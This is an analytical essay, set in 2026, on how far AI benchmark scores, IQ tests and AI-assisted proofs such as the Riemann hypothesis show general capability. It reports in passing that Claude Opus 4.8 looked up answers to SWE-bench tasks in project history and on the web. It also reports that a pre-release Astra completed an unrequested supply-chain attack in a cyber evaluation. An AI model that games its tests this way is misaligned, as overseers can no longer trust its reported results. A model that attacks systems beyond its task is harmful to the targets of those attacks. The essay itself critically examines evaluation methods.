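TrackingAI's public scores have risen at least that fast. The best score rose from just over 100 in March 2024 to 136 in April 2025, a gain of more than two standard deviations, and then to 150 a year later, a gain of slightly less than one. AI IQ, a separate website covered in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, estimates scores for more than 50 models. By its estimates, scores rose about 60 points in 30 months, or 1.6 standard deviations a year. Scores appear to have risen even faster for models that read the images. OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 86 in April 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 a year later, a gain of almost four standard deviations.

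So if Altman was wrong about the speed, he probably underestimated it. But these rates vary widely with the test and its format, and the slowdown in the past year may only mean that the best models have few questions left to improve on.

It is also unclear how much improvement a gain of one standard deviation, or 15 points, represents. A person who goes from 100 to 115 overtakes a third of the population, while a person who goes from 145 to 160 overtakes about one person in 800. IQ points measure how rare a score is among people, so a model that gains 15 points every year isn't necessarily improving by the same amount every year.

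As with time horizons and the ECI, the shape of the curve depends on the unit. A steady gain of 15 points a year is a straight line, but if we plot rarity instead, the same gain is faster than exponential. One person in 740 reaches 145, one in 32,000 reaches 160, one in 3.5 million reaches 175 and one in a billion reaches 190. If AI continued from 150 at Altman's rate, it would reach 200 in the summer of 2029, a score too high to compare it with any actual person.

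### What the scores can still do

The tests can still be useful for comparing models. If two models take the same fresh puzzles in the same format and one solves twice as many, it is better at those puzzles. Lott says his ranking helps him decide which models to try, which doesn't require a model's IQ to mean what a person's does.

The models have also improved on questions they are unlikely to have seen. After o1 did well on the public test, Lott wrote new questions and kept them offline, and o1 was still far ahead of the other models. By April 2025, o3 was 52 points ahead of GPT-4o on the unpublished test. Leaked answers can't easily explain that lead, though the models may have been trained on similar puzzles, which would help them with this type of question and perhaps with little else. Lott had forecast that AI would pass 140 in 2026, and on the public test it did so slightly early.

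Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' scores changed considerably, but their order stayed much the same. But Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Competing companies train their models on different data, and people and language models have even less training in common.

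TrackingAI's rankings depend on whether models take the test in words or images. In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 24 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in words but 12 points lower with images. Across all eight models that took the test both ways, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.12. It rises to 0.68 without GPT-5.4 Pro, which had an odd score of 73. That is decent agreement, but not enough to choose between two models with similar scores.

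Chollet addressed these problems years before anyone gave Claude an IQ test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommends borrowing psychologists' methods instead of their questions. Chollet argues that tests for machines should leave out stored knowledge and focus on how well they learn new skills.

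## What a benchmark score does and does not show

Benchmarks written for machines don't depend on human norms, but they still need construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. If a model scores 95 per cent on a programming benchmark, we know only that 95 per cent of its answers satisfied the scoring rule. To conclude that it can program, we have to assume that the questions were sound, the model hadn't seen them before, the scoring was right, and the tasks resemble the rest of programming. To conclude that it programs better than people, we also need results from people who did the same tasks under similar conditions.

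A program can score well on a test of general capability without being generally capable, as a result from November 2026 illustrates. Researchers at Tsinghua, MIT and other universities had built ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, to test abilities that they say a superintelligence would need. Unizen AI, a Swedish company, says that its program scored about 80 out of 100 on an ordinary laptop. The best language model scored 51.6 when given only the objective and the data for each task. Unizen AI's program solved each task with a mathematical model built only for that task, and used no language model to do so.

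The company did its own scoring on the public version of the tasks, so the score may not hold up. Even if it does, it would not show that the laptop held a superintelligence, because the company's engineers presumably did most of the thinking beforehand, as ANALOGY's programmer did in the 1960s.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem is a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own repair. A program then runs tests that the model is not given. Some check that the fault is gone, and others that everything else still works.

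In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 that seemed sound. Companies then quoted their scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, whenever they released a model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name will fail. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check whether three have been fixed.

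The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the set. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best models, at 81 per cent, could therefore score only about 3 points higher without being marked correct on faulty problems.

Leaked answers raise scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems and solutions, and all three could reproduce details of some of them. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an option from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that option, but the problem description didn't specify it.

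OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a set of longer and more realistic problems, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of software engineers judged 249 broken. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable.

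Some faults make a task easier to pass. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. If we set those aside, about a quarter of the tasks were unfair to the model. A model without inside knowledge should therefore struggle to score much above 75 per cent, but the best models scored higher.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that in 63 per cent of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 solved, the model had looked up the repair in the project's history or on the web, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied their answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent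 of popular AI coding test is broken*.

These figures are second-hand. Looked-up repairs accounted for about 55 of the model's 87 points, yet it lost only 14 points without them. Copying therefore inflated the score considerably but doesn't explain most of it. The model could apparently solve by itself about three-quarters of the tasks where it had looked up a repair, although it may have remembered some of the answers from training.

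### Scoring rules and revised figures

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound and secret, a percentage score means little unless we know how the test awards points. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 per cent for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Suppose a model always completes nine of the ten steps in a computer task. It scores 90 per cent if the tester gives credit for each step, and zero if the tester counts only finished tasks. Partial credit helps researchers track gradual progress, but someone who wants to book a flight needs the system to complete every step, including payment. Comparing one model's partial-credit score with another's full-completion score can't show which model is better, even if both did the same tasks.

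Companies also choose which run to report. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with a score of 98 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five other figures had changed after publication. The FrontierMath score for Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, went from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83. Astra's rate of invented facts went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back.

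OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the harness and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, described this more harshly as "benchmaxxing", their term for re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. The edits don't prove bad faith, because not all of them favoured Astra. OpenAI also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a medical benchmark. But a rival's score that moves by almost ten points in a day is too unstable to show which model is better at mathematics.

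### Puzzles that reward learning

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks so that stored knowledge would help as little as possible. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games.

| Version | What it asks | How people did | How models did |
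|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few examples | Two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent | Opus 5, July 2026: 97.5 per cent |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer harder rules | At least two people solved each task | Opus 4.5, December 2025: 37.6 per cent; Opus 5, July 2026: 90.4 per cent |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover a game's rules and goal by playing | People solved every game | GPT-5.5: 0.4 per cent; Opus 5, July 2026: 30.2 per cent; Astra, September 2026: 62.7 per cent |

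The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table all come from the standard harness. The December figure for ARC-AGI-2 comes from ARC Prize, which also verified 54 per cent for a system that used added software to refine the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that a single commercial model had passed 90 per cent seven months later.

ARC Prize takes its official scores from questions that it doesn't publish. The set is only "semi-private", because ARC Prize has to send the questions to a company's servers to test that company's model, but it is much better protected than SWE-bench ever was. Developers can still practise on similar puzzles. This is harder to object to, since people also get better at puzzles by doing them, although few people do many thousands.

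The human results are also easy to misread. If at least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, some ordinary people can solve each task, but any one person might fail many of them. On ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on how many moves a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished that level. Someone who gets stuck therefore doesn't affect the baseline, but would get a poor score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

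OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low estimate of human performance, but it used ARC Prize's own logs, so others can check the estimate. If it is about right, scoring 100 per cent requires doing much better than an average person, but it doesn't require superhuman ability. ARC Prize didn't look for the best players of unfamiliar games, and its scale barely distinguishes matching the median from easily beating it. In one run, Astra scored 98.6 per cent even though it used about half as many moves per level as the human baseline.

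### One model, two scores

In May 2026 the best models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. To find where the models went wrong, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

OpenAI's staff then examined the failures of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that the harness had caused many of them. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

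The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's answer, which was that a single setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. When Astra came out in September, the foundation ran it both ways. Its standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes that it chose to write. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, kept the hidden reasoning and summarised long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each amount of reasoning that Astra could do before it moved:

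| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher using the adapter with no reasoning setting than using the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter runs were also faster and cheaper, because Astra didn't have to keep working out things it had already worked out.

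In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with its reasoning setting at "none" as at "low". This may be because, without private reasoning, it put more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness preserved. If so, the standard harness partly tests how well a model takes notes.

The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer harness for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers why they made their last move, and the adapter gave Astra no information about the games. For comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the right figures are 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol, since both come from the standard harness. TNW admits that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8, which credits the new model with improvements that came from the software around it.

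A harness that provides more tools can also give a model an unfair advantage over people. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize's human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad. The foundation therefore treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

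OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so its customers get the assembled system and not just the model. TNW therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it concludes that an assembled system earned the 99.9 per cent while OpenAI sells a model. It also makes no sense to look for a model's ability without a harness, because a model can't make a move without one.

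A claim about general intelligence depends on how much of the work the harness does and whether people have to adapt it to each new kind of task. A harness that only provides memory can be used unchanged for a maze and a legal contract. If its designers had written the maze solver themselves, they would deserve the credit, as the designers of Unizen AI's program do.

By this standard Astra's higher score is fair, but its rivals may deserve higher scores too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to other developers. But according to TNW, it uses documented features that any developer can call, and Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Unless Nvidia tailored the harness to these games, Claude Opus 5, a model from July, could already do much of what made Astra famous.

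ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim that it is an AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's result, it said that mastering the benchmark would not prove AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games test a small sample of those skills. Unlike starting a company or raising a child, each game has fixed rules, moves that always have the same effect, and a definite goal to discover.

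### What a bar exam predicts

In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) say they think we would learn very little from even a perfect score on a perfectly run test. Their example is the bar exam. If a law student does well on it, we can reasonably predict that they'll make a competent lawyer, because in people the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. If a language model does well, they say, we have learned only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, not whether it can advise a nervous client or use judgment in an ambiguous case.

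They are right that the exam doesn't test those abilities directly. As with Roivainen's half an IQ test, we can't use what we know about people to infer how a machine would do on the abilities that weren't tested.

But Riemer and Peter also make a stronger claim, that for AI such an exam measures only performance on the exam itself. They argue that developers use benchmarks as targets, and that their models get better at the kinds of question a benchmark contains, like students who cram without understanding. If a score measured nothing more than this, a model that did well on one test should do no better than other models on the next, particularly if the next test had secret questions of an unfamiliar kind.

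Later results are mostly evidence against the stronger claim. Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark in Riemer and Peter's title, has 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from hummingbird anatomy to Biblical Hebrew. Its designers tried each question on the leading models and threw out any that a model answered correctly. OpenAI's o1 scored 8 per cent when the exam came out in early 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3 per cent when Riemer and Peter wrote in January 2026. By September Astra had scored 57.2 per cent, though it used tools that may have given it an advantage over the earlier models.

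Part of that rise came from how the questions were chosen. If you choose questions because certain models got them wrong, those models will score below their real ability, and a new model that is no better but makes different mistakes will score higher. This can explain a modest gain soon after launch, but it can't plausibly explain a rise from 8 per cent to 57.

The ARC-AGI results are even harder to explain as cramming for particular questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and within months Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the same harness, on games whose rules the benchmark's developers had not published. OpenAI could have trained Astra on the 25 public games and others like them, but that training would improve its ability to figure out unfamiliar games, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

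Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, as Krakauer and others found when they looked for a general factor in language models. If developers had prepared their models only for particular tests, scores would be high on those tests and ordinary elsewhere. Developers probably do prepare for all the well-known tests at once, but a model that then passes new tests in mathematics, biology, law and programming has still learned quite a lot.

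Experts who expected the models to fail on new problems have also made poor predictions. ARC Prize had spent years designing tests around the models' weaknesses. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, it predicted that the number of moves would still distinguish people from machines, since an AI system might need far more exploration than a person even when it solved a game, but Astra nearly always needed less.

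So benchmark scores do carry over to new problems, at least those of the kind benchmarks contain, where someone has written a clear question and knows how to check the answer. Humanity's Last Exam says that a high score would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions", but would not by itself suggest AGI or an ability to do research independently. Riemer and Peter's nervous client does not present a problem of this kind. A high correlation among a hundred benchmarks can't show how a model would treat him, because none of them tests that situation.

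A large gain on one benchmark doesn't always come with gains on others. Under the same harness, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. But on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests, Astra scored 61 at its launch, no better than the model it replaced. TNW reports that Astra had improved at long office projects and invented fewer facts, but had got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

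Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tests, so newer scores aren't comparable with that 61. The top three models are almost level on the October 2026 version. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 59, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 57.

Carbon's lead also depends on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon came first on only four of the nine tests and trailed several rivals at office work. The office-work test uses chess-style ratings, and Carbon was 69 points behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, Kimi would beat Carbon about 60 per cent of the time.

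## Discoveries and contests in which AI has surpassed people

Unlike a benchmark question, an unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak, and the failure of everyone who tried it before provides a human comparison. But one success doesn't show how many other problems the system failed to solve or how much of the work a person did, and AI companies often don't disclose either.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

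The hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859 concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

where s is a complex number, meaning one with a real and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a value only if the real part of s is above 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to every s except 1. The extended function equals zero at the negative even integers. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

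The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers lie along the number line. Gauss's formula estimates about 78,627 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in such an estimate for the primes up to x is always less than

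(√x × ln x) / 8π

once x is at least 2,657. At a million this limit is about 550, so the actual error of 129 is well inside it. Mathematicians had checked trillions of zeros by computer before 2026, but no amount of checking could rule out an exception further along.

Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). On 20 November he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no human-readable proof. Software therefore had to check both that every step followed from earlier ones and that the final theorem was really the Riemann hypothesis. The second is easy to get wrong, and CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* says that people had recently found such faults in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

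The groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced a day later that the proof was correct. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), lists four checks. Experts vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's wording. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, assuming only set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

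On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking this version the next day and that the software found no errors. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still hadn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

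The Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly true, but people still don't understand why. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version of the proof at 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave a figure of more than 250,000, then admitted that this was a joke. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation with the help of three AI systems, but it leaves several steps unproved.

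The most readable account so far is a six-page note that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published on 2 December, with help from ChatGPT. She defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). If the sampled average stays below a limit of order T^(2+ε) for every positive ε, the Riemann hypothesis follows, because a zero off the critical line would eventually push the average over the limit. The hardest part of the argument is proving that the average does stay below the limit, and that proof is not in her note and so far exists only in Lean.

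### How much of the proof was Claude's

Alpöge says he chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude determined how many transformations the chain needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

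He hasn't released his prompts or said how much computing power he used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out, so outsiders can't check this division of labour. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a report in which Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

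An earlier attempt gives some idea of what AI can do with little human help. In August, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it did prove that more than two-thirds of the zeros are on the line Riemann predicted. The classic result, by the mathematician Brian Conrey, was two-fifths. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches. The staff contributed little beyond telling it to "keep going", according to Scientific American.

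Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work and that Claude helped formalise it in Lean. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include later work by others, with a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a slightly better figure, 67.35 per cent, from October.

The August result is less famous than the November proof but better evidence of what Claude can do by itself. It also suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, since Claude found the full proof only when it worked with him. But he used an internal version that may have been much better than August's, which could also explain the difference. At the time, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that there was "no pathway" from Claude's August methods to the full hypothesis, so a better model using similar methods would probably still have needed a new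 idea.

Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may also have proved the hypothesis, without AI. His 900-page draft, which he had worked on for almost 12 years, became public hours after Alpöge's announcement and uses a completely different approach. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former thesis adviser, considers it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

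If Masullo's proof holds up, Claude and Alpöge did in six weeks what took one person 12 years, so the result was within human ability. If it fails, they did what the whole field had failed to do for 167 years. Either way, the team included one of the best young number theorists in the world, so the achievement isn't direct evidence that Claude alone surpasses such people.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

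The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The famous problem is whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water would never do so, but if the equations allow it, they would stop giving a valid answer at that point.

OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI agents had shown that a fluid can break down. The proof relied on an outside force designed to cause the breakdown. The Clay Institute's problem statement allows a suitably smooth force, but Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains that mathematicians care most about whether a fluid can break down without one.

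Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released similar results for three related sets of equations, also with a smooth force. They built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described the strategy in a post that day. Small, rapid ripples are added to an existing flow, and the larger flow amplifies them exponentially until they dominate. The process then repeats at a smaller scale. Tao noted that the arguments contained "significant AI input", which Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking.

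The nearly simultaneous announcements led to a dispute. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because he worked at Anthropic, and suspected the company of using his work without permission. OpenAI denied this, and Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI had started its effort only a week earlier, using millions of dollars' worth of computing. If its system worked independently, it was extraordinarily fast. But people using AI tools published closely related results on the same day, so the result doesn't show that the system could do something they couldn't.

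On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted in the following days that the proof depended on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster hadn't yet released. Their companion result with Matei Coiculescu, on the Euler equations for a fluid without internal friction, is more secure. It has both a readable proof and a Lean version. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the day's results by how well people had digested them, with Euler first and Riemann last.

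### Hundreds of manuscripts and 68 problems

In July, Alpöge announced on X that Claude Fable 5 had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is calculated from the rates at which the map stretches and turns space. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. Claude found a map that meets this condition but that no polynomial map can undo.

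A counterexample can be easy to check, unlike 17 million lines of code. The check is to calculate the determinant and show that the map sends two different points to the same place. Several independent mathematicians verified this one, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem.

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger, with 722 manuscripts, although Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Until then, mathematicians couldn't rule out zeros of the zeta function with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI published one proof that no zeros have real parts above 11/12 and another that lowers the limit to 7/8. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, which lowers it to 1/2, has superseded both.

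The quasi-Riemann result is still good evidence, because people have understood it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the argument, and that one called its implications "staggering". *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gives another proof, with a weaker limit of 599/600. *On the Distribution of Prime Factors of ⌊αn²⌋* (2026) already uses OpenAI's theorem to prove another result. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime.

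It is harder to say how much human help OpenAI's system had. These papers list only "OpenAI" as author. A spokesperson told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the quasi-Riemann paper was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI", which leaves the division of labour unclear.

The release also doesn't include the system's failure rate. If the system solved 700 of 1,000 problems, it is far better than any mathematician who has ever lived, but if it solved 700 of 100,000, it is still remarkably productive, though anyone who gives it a particular problem should expect it to fail.

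A test by Epoch AI does include the failures. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 68 of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget for each attempt. Astra solved two, or about 3 per cent. Nobody gave mathematicians the same problems under the same limits, and many good mathematicians would have solved none. But the Riemann proof does not mean that an AI system can now solve every open problem it is given. Astra is weaker than the internal models behind the most famous results, so 3 per cent probably understates what OpenAI and Anthropic can do.

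### Persuasion, network attacks and an enzyme

Outside mathematics, the best evidence that AI surpasses leading individuals comes from persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and other researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

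The donations are better evidence of persuasion than people saying they were convinced, because donating costs them money. Competitive debaters are good but imperfect opponents, since they learn to win over judges who score their arguments, which isn't quite the same as persuading an ordinary listener. Politicians, negotiators and sales staff also persuade people by building trust over months or years. The study therefore supports the claim that AI is better than skilled individuals at persuading people in the kinds of exchange it tested, rather than at persuasion in general.

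The AI Security Institute has also tested how well models attack simulated computer systems. In September it reported results for a pre-release version of Astra that ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, though nobody had asked it to attack those targets. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 6.3 per cent of runs.

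That is a large improvement in a dangerous ability, but a completion rate alone doesn't show how Astra compares with people. Astra would be well below leading security experts if they completed the same attack 90 per cent of the time, and well above them if they completed it 5 per cent of the time. Astra might also have an advantage in cost, since a program that succeeds in three runs out of ten can be run again.

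Biology provides the weakest case. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude used those findings, the discovery was at least partly the group's. If Claude reached the result independently, it matched a specialist laboratory in much less time, but the laboratory had made the discovery first.

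The dispute shows why it is hard to credit a discovery to an AI model. The model can't have copied the solution to an unsolved problem from a published answer, but it may have drawn on the unpublished ideas that researchers type into these systems every day. To show that the model made the discovery itself, a company would have to disclose what the model had access to.

### How far the highest tier is met

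In February, Chen and his co-authors stopped short of claiming that AI had reached the top tier of their scale, which requires it to make revolutionary discoveries and consistently outperform experts in a range of fields.

Whether AI has now made a revolutionary discovery depends partly on what "revolutionary" means. If it means answering a question that a whole field had failed to answer for generations, the Riemann proof qualifies, at least as a joint achievement. The quasi-Riemann result arguably does too, though OpenAI's contribution is still unclear. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, had given only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year. In October, Tao had thought that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by about 2050.

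Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. After the announcement he said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He made that judgment early, and the chain of transformations may turn out to be the kind of new connection he had in mind, but mathematicians have to understand it first.

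AI does not meet the other requirement, steady superiority in a range of fields. Astra solved two of 68 Erdős problems, which is impressive but not steady. The persuasion study adds one field, the attack results lack a human comparison, and credit for the enzyme is disputed. AI has therefore partly reached the top tier in mathematics, and there is much less reason to think it has done so elsewhere.

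Claude and Alpöge needed six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it apparently takes much less general ability than many people had assumed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove it. Some people take the proof as a sign of something much bigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, wrote after Alpöge's announcement that people had named this result in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary". But those people chose it because it was so hard for humans.

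### Driving and housework

LeCun answered Musk by pointing to the shortcomings of self-driving cars and robots. A common reply is that driving and housework are physical skills, which are separate from intelligence. A brilliant mathematician, for example, may be a terrible driver.

The reply works only if the problem is in the machine's physical hardware. A person can test this by controlling the same machine remotely. People can drive a car using its cameras, and in demonstrations they have cooked and cleaned with remotely controlled robot arms. The hardware is therefore good enough for at least some of the work that robots can't yet do reliably by themselves, and for that work they lack perception and judgment.

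A better reply is that Claude and Astra are not the programs that drive cars, and the successes and failures of driving software aren't evidence about how well a language model reasons. But this defends only a modest claim, since a system with superhuman general capability would itself be able to drive a car.

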